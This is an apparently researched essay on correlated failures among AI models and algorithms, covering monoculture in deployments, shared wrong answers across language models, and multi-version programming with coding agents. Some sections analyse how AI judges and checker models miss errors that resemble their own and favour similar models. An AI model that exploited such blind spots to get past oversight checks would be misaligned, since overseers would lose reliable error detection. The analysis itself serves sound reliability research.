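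One way to derive the model is to divide a task into many small steps. Each step has the same chance of failure, independent of the others, and a single failed step ruins the task. Independence between the steps of one task would not make two deployments independent, because a bad update could raise the failure rate for every user at once, and each agent's record would still follow Ord's curve.

The assumption that one failed step ruins the task is also doubtful, because models can recover from mistakes. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports that, after a detected error, models trained to reason at length still solved 40.8% of problems in a mathematics test, compared with 17.8% for ordinary models. On a logic test, they recovered less often than ordinary models. Recovery may be harder for agents. Li and colleagues classified about 80% of failed attempts, averaged across models,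 as cases where the agent did not recover from a tool error, an unmet condition or an unsuccessful search.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord abandoned his assumption that agents fail at a constant rate throughout a task. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data, with an extra parameter that equals 1 if the failure rate is constant and is lower if the rate falls as the task goes on. The estimates for AI agents clustered around 0.6, and Ord noted that all of them were significantly below 1. Agents therefore did better on very long tasks than his constant-rate model had predicted, and worse on short ones.

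A falling curve has another possible explanation, which Ord had mentioned in a footnote to the first paper. Suppose that half of all one-hour tasks are easy for an agent, with 90% success, and half are hard, with 10%, so the average is 50%. If each kind keeps its own constant failure rate, the agent completes 81% of the easy two-hour tasks and 1% of the hard ones, or 41% overall. A single constant rate would give 25%. The failure rate seems to fall during the second hour only because the agent has already failed most of the hard tasks.

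*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that curves of success against task length cannot rule out this explanation. Repeated runs can help under certain assumptions. In the example, an agent that attempts a one-hour task twice succeeds both times in 41% of cases, as often as it completes a two-hour task once. The two figures match whenever each task has a constant failure rate. If the rate fell during a task, the agent would succeed in both short runs less often than in the single long run.

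Zhao found no clear evidence of such a fall for any model in METR's data. For the five leading models in the older of two data releases, the evidence pointed to a rate that rises during a task. In the newer release, the result depended on how METR obtained the human times. Zhao's method assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, which the data cannot confirm. A rising rate could also mean that tasks become harder for AI faster than they become longer for people.

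So the simple model is still a rough guide to how success declines with task length, but it isn't evidence that failures are random and spread evenly over the work. METR's tasks differ in difficulty even when they take people the same time, and an agent's failures are concentrated on the hard ones.

### When the mix of tasks changes

Repeated failure on one task does little harm to a large pool of deployments if the cause is peculiar to that task. The cause becomes a common one when many deployments receive tasks of the same kind. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, sorts its tasks into three groups, labelled "go", "divert" and "stop". In the "divert" group, 11 of 13 agents solved no task three times out of three. The pattern is milder in the office tasks, where Kimi-K3 succeeded in 82% of attempts in retail but only 41% in IT support for a bank's staff.

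The danger is easy to miss in an average failure rate. Suppose firms give a model 1,000 tasks, 100 each of ten types, and it fails 100 of them. In case A, every run has a 10% chance of failing, whatever the task. In case B, the model always fails on one type, such as questions about a certain tax form, and never on the others. If the government then extends the form to millions more people and that type grows to 60% of the work, the expected failure rate stays at 10% in case A but rises to 60% in case B.

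| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures with the original mix | about 100 | 100 |
| Tasks that fail both of two attempts | about 10 | 100 |
| Tasks that succeed in all five of five attempts | about 590 | 900 |
| Failures when the tax form makes up 60% of tasks | about 100 | 600 |
| Failures when no task involves the tax form | about 100 | 0 |

In both cases, the model is the same before and after the change. In case B, the common factor is the share of tasks that involve the form, and the number of failures rises sixfold with it.

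A good average record therefore cannot show that failures are independent. Rabanser and colleagues make the same point about accuracy scores. An agent that fails predictably on certain tasks gets the same score as one that fails equally often at random. Checking whether the failure rate fluctuates from year to year would not help either. As long as the mix stays fixed, case B produces exactly 100 failures every year, while case A typically varies by about ten in either direction, so the model in case B would look steadier.

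Repeated attempts do separate the two cases, and show that GPT-6 Astra is closer to case B and Kimi-K3 closer to case A, although neither is a pure example. Anyone who chose a model by pass^k alone would prefer case B, where 900 tasks are always solved instead of 590. That might be the right choice, because a firm that knew about the weakness in case B could send every question about the tax form to a person and have no failures left, whereas in case A it would not know which tasks to send.

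That remedy works only if someone has already found the weakness. If a buyer tested both models on work that happened not to include the tax form, the model in case A would fail about one task in ten and the model in case B would fail none, however many times the buyer repeated the test.

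## Many products built on a few models

A weakness like the one in the tax-form example affects only one buyer if nobody else uses the model, but if a thousand firms use it, the same form could cause failures at all of them. The likelihood of that depends on what their deployments have in common.

### What deployments can share

Products are most alike when they send requests to the same model through its developer's interface. A law firm's contract checker and a travel company's chatbot may use identical weights and differ only in the instructions and documents each firm supplies. Any flaw in the model that the instructions don't correct is then in both products, and the developer can change both at once by updating the model.

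A firm can also train an existing model further on its own examples, which is called fine-tuning, or train a smaller model to imitate a larger one's answers, which is called distillation. The resulting model may inherit flaws from the original, although the extra training may also remove some. Even models developed separately may have learned from the same collections of text or images. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) treat both shared models and shared training data as monoculture in *Picking on the Same Person*.

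Unrelated models can still run in the same cloud company's data centres. A fault there usually stops a product altogether, which people notice sooner than a wrong answer.

Companies also share models through specialist vendors. Bommasani and colleagues report that in 2021 about 700 companies, including over 30% of the Fortune 100, relied on the same vendor of hiring software, HireVue. They may not all have used the same algorithm, since a vendor can adjust its product for each client.

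### How concentrated the use is

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports a survey that the Bank ran with the Financial Conduct Authority. The survey covered 118 firms, according to Central Banking's *AI is a double-edged sword for cyber security*. The top three providers in each category made up 73% of the cloud providers that firms reported, 44% of the model providers and 33% of the data providers. These are shares of the providers named, which may differ from shares of the work done. Third parties supplied a third of AI uses, up from 17% in 2022, and foundation models accounted for 17% of uses. So most AI uses in British finance in 2024 did not run on a foundation model, though many probably ran in a few companies' data centres.

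More recent figures suggest that the market for language models has become less concentrated. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) uses the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of all suppliers' percentage shares and equals 10,000 when one supplier has the whole market. In the market for running language models, the index fell from 4,558 to 2,086 over three years, equivalent to going from just over two equal-sized suppliers to just under five.

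The index divided by 10,000 is the chance that two randomly chosen units of demand go to the same supplier. Suppose each supplier offers one model, all the models fail equally often, and failures have correlation r within a model and zero between models. In a very large pool of tasks, the variance of the failure rate is then r s² multiplied by that chance. The fall in the index that Du reports would therefore reduce the standard deviation of the failure rate by about a third. The true reduction is probably smaller, because models from different makers give identical wrong answers more often than chance predicts.

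An index of suppliers can also miss concentration in the models, because several companies may host the same open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that, among frequently used families of open-weight models, a few received a large fraction of the requests. It also found old versions in use alongside newer ones. When products are slow to switch versions, a faulty new version reaches fewer of them, but old faults stay in use after the developer has repaired them.

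### Whether sharing makes failures coincide

Common parts do not guarantee common failures, because the shared part may be reliable and the failures may come from elsewhere. Bommasani and colleagues measure the effect through systemic failure, in which every system that a person deals with fails that person. They compare how often this happens with how often it would happen if the systems failed independently:

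H = (share of people whom every system fails) / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ)

Here p₁ to pₖ are the failure rates of the k systems. If three employers each wrongly reject 20% of good candidates and their errors are independent, the expected share of good candidates rejected by all three is 0.8%. If all three reject the same 20%, H is 25, even though each employer's error rate is still 20%.

For two systems with the same failure rate p, the correlation between their failures is (H − 1)p/(1 − p). When failures are rare, H can therefore be large while the correlation is small. At a failure rate of 1%, an H of 10 gives a correlation of about 0.09.

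Bommasani and colleagues first tested the effect of shared training data. They used American census records to build models that predicted whether people had a job, how their income compared with the poverty line and whether they had health insurance. In one version, all three models learned from the same sample of people, while in the other, each had its own sample of the same size from the same records. They ran similar comparisons on other data, including German credit records. Error rates were nearly identical in the two versions, but models that shared a sample generally failed the same people more often. There were exceptions, and the difference faded as the samples grew, because large samples from one source resemble each other.

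In the census result, mistakes about a person's job and mistakes about their insurance fell on the same people more often than they would have if the errors were independent. This counts against the claim that each failure is specific to its task. One possible reason is that all three models used the same census answers about each person, so someone with an unusual record could be difficult for all of them. Checks by racial group showed little of this pattern, so an audit that compared only group averages could have missed it.

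The results for foundation models were mixed. In one experiment, models had to spot earrings or necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Some used CLIP, a foundation model for images, while others learned from the celebrity photographs alone. Bommasani and colleagues expected the models built on CLIP to have more failures in common, but they had fewer. They suspect that the other models had picked up quirks of the celebrity photographs, and that CLIP's much broader training helped to prevent this.

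How developers adapted the foundation model also mattered. Leaving CLIP's weights unchanged and adding a small classifier produced more shared failures than fine-tuning did. The same was true of RoBERTa, a language model, in a comparison of failure rates for men and women. But adjusting 0.08% of RoBERTa's weights had about the same effect as fine-tuning all of them, so the proportion of shared weights is a poor guide to the risk of shared failures. Products that call a model through an interface resemble the case where the weights are unchanged, which is a reason for concern. However, CLIP and RoBERTa are far smaller than the models firms use now.

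*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) used an audit of nine commercial systems from companies including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, three each for recognising emotions in faces, recognising spoken commands and judging the sentiment of text. In all 11 datasets, the three systems failed together more often than they would if their failures were independent. The table shows four of the datasets, with the expected rates and ratios calculated from the published error rates.

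| Dataset | Task | Error rate of the best system | All three fail, if independent | All three fail, observed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Sentiment | 13.6% | 1.4% | 4.3% | 3 |
| DIGIT | Speech | 21.7% | 2.7% | 12.9% | 5 |
| WAIMAI | Sentiment | 11.0% | 0.3% | 6.5% | 22 |
| FLUENT | Speech | 1.9% | 0.004% | 1.0% | about 260 |

FLUENT has 30,000 recordings. If the three systems failed independently, all three would fail on about one of them, but they all failed on about 300. This ratio of observed to expected joint failures was the largest of the four, even though these products were the most accurate and failed together least often.

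Improving individual products did not reduce shared failures much either. On average, only 10% of a system's improvement came on items that both of its rivals got wrong, although such items made up 27% of those it could have improved on. When Amazon's sentiment system became more accurate between 2020 and 2021, it corrected 78 items in WAIMAI that all three systems had failed, but it began to fail on 78 others that both rivals already got wrong.

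Some items may simply be hard, so none of this proves that shared components caused the failures. Toups and colleagues found that the three systems were more likely to fail together on faces that human labellers disagreed about, but they also failed together on some that nearly all the labellers agreed on. For difficulty alone to explain the results, about a quarter of the items would have to be around three and a half times as hard as the average. The team could not test for shared components. Toups said in Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) that they knew nothing about the training data or models behind the products.

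People also make the same mistakes as each other. On 656 images of skin lesions, two dermatologists' results coincided more than those of two AI models. But the models, unlike the doctors, had a particular problem with dark skin. Both models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often on the darkest skin than they would have if their failures were independent, and 1.5 points less often on the lightest. Replacing doctors with an equal number of different models might therefore not increase common failures overall, but a country has thousands of dermatologists and might use only a handful of models.

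### A better algorithm that leaves firms worse off

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that firms may adopt a shared algorithm even when sharing it hurts them. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates using its own human evaluator or a somewhat more accurate algorithm available to both. The human evaluators make independent errors, but the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

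Suppose three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. Each human evaluator ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. (Each extra pair in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by 0.5 for an evaluator and by 0.46 for the algorithm.) The table shows the average value of a firm's hire.

| | Rival uses its evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
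|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its evaluator | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 6.38 | 6.18 |

Each firm does better by choosing the algorithm, whatever its rival does. Both therefore adopt it and get 6.18 each, although they would have got 6.21 each by keeping their separate evaluators. The firm that hires second bears the loss. With a shared ranking, it has to take the second candidate on the list because its rival has hired the first, whereas a separate evaluator might have preferred someone else who was still available. A more accurate rival is also more likely to have already hired the best candidate.

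Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if two conditions hold, then for any level of evaluator accuracy, some more accurate algorithm creates this trap. When two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice must be better on average than its second. The firm that hires second must also do better when its rival's ranking is less accurate.

The loss in the example is less than half a percent, and the trap exists only when the algorithm ranks the best candidate first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. Above that range, both firms gain from sharing the algorithm. The result is still surprising because it requires no accident or change in conditions. For the same reason, it is not a model of 2008, when conditions did change.

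### The defence of monoculture

Raghavan later co-wrote a defence of monoculture, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026), which begins with the fear that a shared algorithm will shut the same people out of every job. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, 10 will be left without one, whether or not the firms share an algorithm. Even under a shared algorithm, a candidate who narrowly loses at one firm can be the favourite at the next, because the first firm has hired the person ranked above them. With separate algorithms, someone whom every firm ranks second may still get no job if each firm has a different favourite.

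A shared algorithm could still exclude a whole social group by ranking all its members last. Hedden and Raghavan reply that separate algorithms can also exclude a group, even if none of them ranks all its members last. Which system is more dangerous then depends on what one assumes about the algorithms' biases. They add that discrimination and other faults may be easier to detect under monoculture, because the results follow directly from one ranking. With many algorithms, the results also depend on how the rankings interact and on the order in which firms hire.

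Hedden and Raghavan accept that a group of independent algorithms has more information than one algorithm of similar quality. Their answer is an ensemble, a single algorithm that combines many. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, an ensemble that averaged all the firms' estimates chose the best people. Separate algorithms came close behind, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worse. They admit that ensembles may be impractical, because someone would have to gather the information each firm now collects for itself.

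They also rely on a limit to how much harm firms can do by choosing freely. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, prove that if each firm picks whichever ranking suits it best, the people hired are worth on average at least half as much as under the best possible arrangement. (This is Robert Kleinberg, whereas Jon Kleinberg wrote the 2021 paper.) The proof compares the firms' actual hires with those they would make under the best arrangement, and considers two cases:

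- Firms earlier in the order have already hired candidates who make up at least half of the best total. The actual total then includes their value, so it is at least half the best.
- Otherwise, candidates worth more than half of the best total are still available when the firms that would have hired them get their turn. Those firms could have done at least as well on average by switching to the rankings they use in the best arrangement. Since no firm gains by switching, the actual total must be at least half the best here too.

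The guarantee requires that, for any two candidates, each ranking is at least as likely to put them in the right order as in the wrong one. Kleinberg and colleagues show that the guarantee weakens if rankings are biased. If the wrong order can be twice as likely as the right one, the guaranteed share of the best total drops from a half to a fifth. With no limit on the bias, the best total can exceed the actual one by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of firms. Hedden and Raghavan call the possible harm modest, which understates a possible loss of half, though they note that the loss can be much smaller outside contrived cases.

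Hedden and Raghavan take most seriously the objection that a shared algorithm may stop learning. If a good candidate makes a poor start, everyone who relies on the same record may stop considering that person and never discover the mistake. Separate groups of users give the candidate several independent chances. Hedden and Raghavan prove a version of this for repeated choices between two options: people who share all their information are more likely, in the long run, to misjudge which option is better. They reply that large platforms deliberately try uncertain options, and that ensembles recover much of what ordinary monoculture loses.

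### Failures without an offset

Most of this defence concerns settings like hiring, where rejecting one person leaves the job open for another. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that film awards are different, because every jury can choose the same actor, and they leave medicine and criminal justice to later work. A missed fracture in one hospital does not give a patient elsewhere a correct diagnosis, and a security hole in one firm's software does not make another firm's software safer.

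Suppose 100 hospitals each see 20 fractures of an unusual kind every year, and any AI model has a 5% chance of a flaw that makes it miss all of them. If the hospitals use 100 unrelated models, about five models will have the flaw and the hospitals will miss about 100 fractures a year. The chance that more than ten models have it is only about 1%. If all the hospitals use one model, they have a 95% chance of missing none of these fractures and a 5% chance of missing all 2,000. The average is 100 in both cases. In the hiring example, ten people are always left without a job, but here a shared model can make the number of missed fractures either 0 or 2,000.

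The limit on welfare loss doesn't help here, because it applies to averages. Its proof also depends on the offset, since a candidate one firm misses still counts toward welfare if another firm hires them. But the trap that Kleinberg and Raghavan describe doesn't arise here either. One hospital's correct diagnosis doesn't leave fewer for the others, so each can adopt the most accurate model without making the average worse.

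If the shared model had only a 2% chance of the flaw, the hospitals would miss an average of 40 fractures a year instead of 100. But they would also have a 2% chance of missing all 2,000, which is practically impossible with 100 unrelated models. Sharing is the better choice if the harms simply add up, but it may not be if 2,000 missed fractures at once do more damage than the same number spread over many years.

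Ensembles also work outside hiring, where several models can examine the same X-ray. If three models each have an independent 5% chance of having the flaw, a majority vote has only a 0.7% chance of missing the fractures. But the commercial systems that Toups and colleagues studied failed together far more often than independent ones would, so a real ensemble might help much less. The hospital would also have to pay for three models.

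The best argument for sharing a model may be that flaws are easier to detect. A doctor who discovers the flaw at one hospital can warn the other 99, and one repair can fix the model for all of them. With separate models, each hospital has to find its own flaw. But someone has to connect the cases first. Kathleen Creel, who worked on both studies of systemic failure, told Stanford HAI that software providers may not know their systems are all failing the same people. Hospitals that stay on an old version would not receive the repair, and the repair cannot undo earlier missed diagnoses.

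Lending has features of both cases. Hedden and Raghavan group it with hiring because lenders have a limited amount of money, so refusing one borrower leaves more for another. That reasoning applies to people whom lenders wrongly turn away but not to bad loans, because if every lender's model overrates the same kind of borrower, losses can rise at all of them together. Kleinberg and Raghavan quote Citron and Pasquale on such a failure, in which lenders' methods of assessing credit had converged and then "failed spectacularly when macroeconomic conditions changed".

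## Whether different models make the same mistakes

A firm that worries about depending on one model can buy a second from another supplier and either split the work between them or have one check the other. How much this helps depends on how often the two models fail on the same tasks. Even independent models sometimes fail together by chance, so researchers need a baseline estimate of how often this would happen. The choice of baseline matters a great deal.

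### Identical wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models, most of them on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, where each question has three wrong options, the models agreed 60% of the time, compared with the third expected if they picked at random among the wrong options. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have nine wrong options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

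A firm that asks two models the same question and investigates only when their answers differ will miss identical errors. At the Helm rate, it would miss 60% of the cases in which both models were wrong.

Buying from a different supplier did not guarantee a different model. On Helm, one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two. Models from the same company agreed more often than others, by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. In the Helm data, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average also agreed about 13 points more often than two average ones. A buyer who picks the best model from each of two companies may therefore get less diversity than expected.

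The 60% figure applies only to cases where both models are wrong. It doesn't measure how often that happens, so it is not a failure correlation. The baseline is also easy to exceed, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If a question requires converting miles to kilometres and one option is the answer in miles, students who have never met will choose it too.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, started from an older measure called error consistency, which Geirhos and colleagues had designed for comparing image classifiers with people:

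k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Agreement here means both models are right or both are wrong. If two independent models are each right 90% of the time, they are both right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so the expected agreement is 82%. If they actually agree on 91%, k is 0.5. For two equally accurate models, k equals the failure correlation.

Goel and colleagues changed the measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to use the probabilities that the models give to each option instead of only their final choices. It still assumes that independent models would spread their errors evenly over the wrong options, a weakness it shares with the baseline that Kim and colleagues used. Goel and colleagues compared more than 100 models with downloadable weights and found that the more capable models were, the more they resembled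 other developers' models of similar capability.

They also had nine models judge answers from 39 models without seeing the correct solutions. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). Judges generally gave higher marks to models that resembled them. This is partly because good models resemble good judges, but the relationship remained after the team adjusted for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65.

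Kim and colleagues found a simple reason why a model judging other models' answers can be too lenient. A judge that compares answers with its own accepts a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake, and rejects a right answer to a question it gets wrong itself. The judges they tested therefore tended to overrate models weaker than themselves and underrate stronger ones.

### Forecasts and shared surprises

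The highest correlation comes from forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probabilities of 568 events from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, or 0.78 after Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for human forecasters and concludes that the three models work like "a single oracle with noise".

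This measure is flawed because the same outcome enters both errors. Suppose two people answer every question by independently drawing a random number between 0 and 1, and half of the events happen. Both errors are negative when an event happens and positive when it doesn't. The variance of each person's error is 1/12 from the random number plus 1/4 from the outcome, and only the outcome is shared. The correlation is therefore (1/4)/(1/3), or 0.75, even though the forecasts are unrelated.

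The three models were much better than random guessers, so 0.75 is not the right baseline for them, but zero isn't either. The human range comes from an earlier study with different questions, so it can't establish the right baseline. All three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias.

Someone who bet on all three forecasts would lose every bet after a surprise, whatever the reason the forecasts were wrong. But if the outcome was just hard to predict, consulting a fourth model from another company, or a person, would not have helped. The same difficulty arises with multiple-choice questions.

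### When some questions are hard for everyone

Suppose 90% of a firm's tasks are easy and 10% are hard. Two models each fail 5% of the easy tasks and 55% of the hard ones, and within each group their failures are independent. Each model then fails 10% of all tasks. If their failures were independent overall, both would fail on 1% of tasks, but both fail on 3.25%, which is a failure correlation of 0.25. Their failures can be correlated even if the models have nothing in common except the tasks, because both fail more often on the hard ones.

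Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that earlier baselines leave this out. (Nikhil Garg worked on both this study and the one by Kim and colleagues.) They replace those baselines with a formula that psychologists use to analyse exams:

P(model j is right on item i) = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is higher for easier items, and aᵢ describes how sharply the item separates able models from weak ones. Φ is the same function as in the one-factor model. Jo and colleagues estimated these values from the models' answers, subtracted the predicted chance of success from each actual result, and measured the correlation in what was left. They treated every answer option as a separate item, so their baseline also accounts for wrong options that nearly every model tends to choose.

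Most of the correlation disappeared on HELM, and for some pairs of models it went from strongly positive to slightly negative. It also shrank on the Hugging Face data, but some of it remained.

Jo and colleagues warn against concluding that the models on Helm are close to independent once difficulty is taken out, because they inferred difficulty from the same models' answers instead of measuring it separately. If ten copies of one model take a test of 100 questions and all fail the same ten, the method will classify those ten questions as extremely hard and the other 90 as extremely easy, and it will find no correlation left to explain. Adding models of a different kind that solve most of the ten questions would show that the questions were not hard and that the copies shared a weakness.

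Jo and colleagues showed this effect by training 40 random forests to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. When they analysed these models alone, the models seemed uncorrelated, but the correlation appeared as they added models of other types. OpenAI's models on Helm also looked uncorrelated until the analysis included models from other companies. Analysing only similar models can therefore hide how similar they are. Jo and colleagues say they cannot tell whether this explains the result for Helm as a whole.

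The Hugging Face models come from a wider range of developers, so they allow a firmer conclusion. When Jo and colleagues represented ability with two dimensions instead of one, the models formed two clusters. The clusters corresponded roughly to developer and model family, not to strengths in particular subjects. Jo and colleagues take this as evidence of some real monoculture.

A baseline can also be too flexible. One that gives every model its own chance of success on every question can explain any pattern of agreement. Jo and colleagues prove a version of this, so data alone cannot determine how much agreement is excessive. Researchers must first say which kinds of agreement to treat as normal.

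Explaining a correlation does not remove it, though, for someone who depends on the models. Difficulty plays much the same role here as the common factor in the one-factor model, because the remaining failures are independent once difficulty is held fixed. An analyst in 2007 could likewise have said that mortgages defaulted more or less independently after allowing for house prices. That would have been roughly true, but it would have been no use to bondholders, who were still exposed to a fall in those prices.

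The comparison is imperfect because a single draw of the common factor affects the whole pool in the one-factor model, whereas each task has its own difficulty. If hard tasks stay at 10% of the work, both models in the example will fail on the same 3.25% or so of tasks, and the firm can plan for that. The danger comes when many hard tasks arrive together. If they grow to 60% of the work, as the tax form did earlier, each model will fail on 35% of tasks, and both will fail on about 18%.

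A test of whether AI companies have converged on the same methods therefore needs a baseline that allows for task difficulty. A firm deciding whether to pay for a second model should count how many of its own tasks both models fail, without adjusting for difficulty. Difficulty matters to the firm mainly when it chooses a remedy, since tasks that are hard for every current model may need a person rather than another supplier's model.

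### A worker and a checker

Suppose one model does the work and gets 10% of tasks wrong, and a second model checks it and misjudges 10% of tasks. If only the worker fails, the checker catches the error. If only the checker fails, it raises a false alarm. If both fail, the error gets through. By the earlier definition of failure correlation, the chance that both fail is

q = p² + r p(1 − p)

With p at 10%, this gives:

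| Failure correlation | Both fail | The models disagree | Worker's errors that the checker catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 18% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 13.5% | 67.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 9% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 0% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the checker catches fewer than half of the worker's errors, although it is still right on 90% of tasks. A firm might not notice the problem because, as the third column shows, the models disagree less often and there are fewer false alarms as the correlation rises. The process therefore seems to run more smoothly even though the checker is catching fewer errors.

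Real correlations between AI judges seem to lie mostly in the middle of this range. *SynthAVE* (2026), which describes a method of labelling products for online shops, reports results for a panel of 21 judges that differed in model or instructions. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.53 if they belonged to the same model family and 0.34 if they did not. If those values applied to the worker and checker above, both would fail on about 5.8% of tasks with a checker from the same family and 4.1% with one from another family. Switching families would be worthwhile, but it would close only about a third of the gap between 5.8% and the 1% expected if their errors were independent. The correlations could be different for other work.

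Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. By the earlier formula for the variance of an average, n equally correlated votes carry as much information as a smaller number of independent ones:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

At *SynthAVE*'s average correlation of 0.36, the 21 judges come to about 2.6 effective votes, and even a thousand would stay below 2.8.

Two other studies found much the same. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.39 and an effective number of votes of 2.18. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones. That study also compared two Qwen judges that differed only in the random seed used in training. Their errors had a correlation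 of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models, so most of the correlation remained when the models were different.

The effective number measures how much the average vote scatters, so a low number doesn't mean the verdicts are bad. *SynthAVE*'s panel did better than any of its individual judges. But a unanimous vote of ten models is weaker evidence than agreement among ten unrelated experts.

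*Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes that a firm test its checker by comparing the checker's miss rate on the worker's own errors with its miss rate on known errors planted from another source. In the second-last row of the table, the checker would miss 10% of the planted errors but 55% of the worker's, a ratio of 5.5. Testing with planted errors alone would make this checker look far better than it was. The article recommends repeating the measurement for each type of error and after every change of model, since a checker may be independent of the worker on one type of error but not on another.

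### Programs written by separate teams

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In the 1970s, Chen and Avizienis proposed multi-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program, the versions run side by side, and the output is whatever most of them produce. If the versions fail independently, adding more of them makes a wrong majority very unlikely.

Knight and Leveson showed in 1986 that this condition can fail. They asked 27 students at two universities to write a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor missile, given a set of radar points. The students worked from the same specification without communicating. Each program had to pass 200 test cases before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random cases in the main trial. Later analysis traced most of the joint failures to a few mistakes, mainly in geometry.

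Eckhardt and Lee had already explained in 1985 why this was likely. Some inputs are hard for everyone, so the chance that two programs both fail is the product of their failure rates plus the covariance of difficulty. In the example with easy and hard tasks, the product is 1% and the covariance is 2.25%, which add up to the 3.25%. Jo and colleagues build this effect into their baseline, whereas Eckhardt and Lee saw shared difficulty as the reason not to trust the second program.

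*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes a repeat of this experiment with AI agents. Of 69 programs, 48 passed the first 200 test cases and were then run on a million more. At least two programs failed together on 429 of those cases, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Mistakes in geometry were again the main cause. Two conditions in the specification depend, in effect, on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle through all three points, which is enormous when the points lie almost in a line, even though a much smaller circle would contain them. Programs in all three languages and from several agents made this mistake.

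Ron and colleagues then formed every possible group of three programs and let the majority decide. The average number of failures fell from 387 per program to 131 per group, which they consider strong evidence that the technique is useful. However, most of the improvement came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times; the other 47 averaged about 173 failures. No group failed more than 419 times, but nearly a third failed at least once, and the average of 131 is about what one would get if each of those had failed 419 times. So voting removed the failures peculiar to one program and left those that programs shared, much as averaging removes only the diversifiable part of variance.

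The experiment covers one specification. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covers 224 programming-contest problems, twelve models and five languages. It includes only programs that passed three basic tests. Its baseline distributes each program's failures at random over the tests, so if one program fails 6 of 30 tests and another fails 5, they share one failure on average. About 66% of pairs of programs shared significantly more failures than that baseline on ordinary inputs, and 72% did on extreme ones, such as the largest input a problem allows.

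This baseline treats all tests within a group as equally hard, so the objection from Jo and colleagues applies to it as well. But Nogueira and colleagues also measured how much voting helped, which a buyer would want to know. On average, a single program had an 88% chance of passing every test for its problem. A majority of three raised this to 90%, and a majority of five to 91%. The table shows how much of the gain expected if programs failed independently these majorities achieved.

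| Programs in the vote | All from the same model | From at least two models |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 44% |
| 5 | 24% | 44% |

Using different models mattered more than using different programming languages, and changing the instructions made hardly any difference. The best pair of models for this purpose, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 59% of the possible gain with three programs and 69% with five. But no combination beat the best single model, GPT-OSS, which was right 98% of the time on its own. The most reliable pair reached 97%. A buyer who already knows which model is best may gain nothing by adding a weaker one to the vote. But that knowledge can go out of date, and a second model then gives some protection against having chosen badly.

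Nogueira and colleagues found that the strongest models had the most distinctive failures, whereas Kim, Goel and their colleagues found that better models were more alike. The studies measured different things. In the programming study by Nogueira and colleagues, weak models often made the same simple mistakes, such as using a method too slow for large inputs. Strong models avoided those mistakes, so they had fewer in common. The multiple-choice studies by Kim, Goel and their colleagues also compared which wrong answer the models gave, and strong models may converge on the most plausible one. Neither result shows what to expect from the newest models, because Nogueira and colleagues did not test the largest models and the multiple-choice studies date from early 2025.

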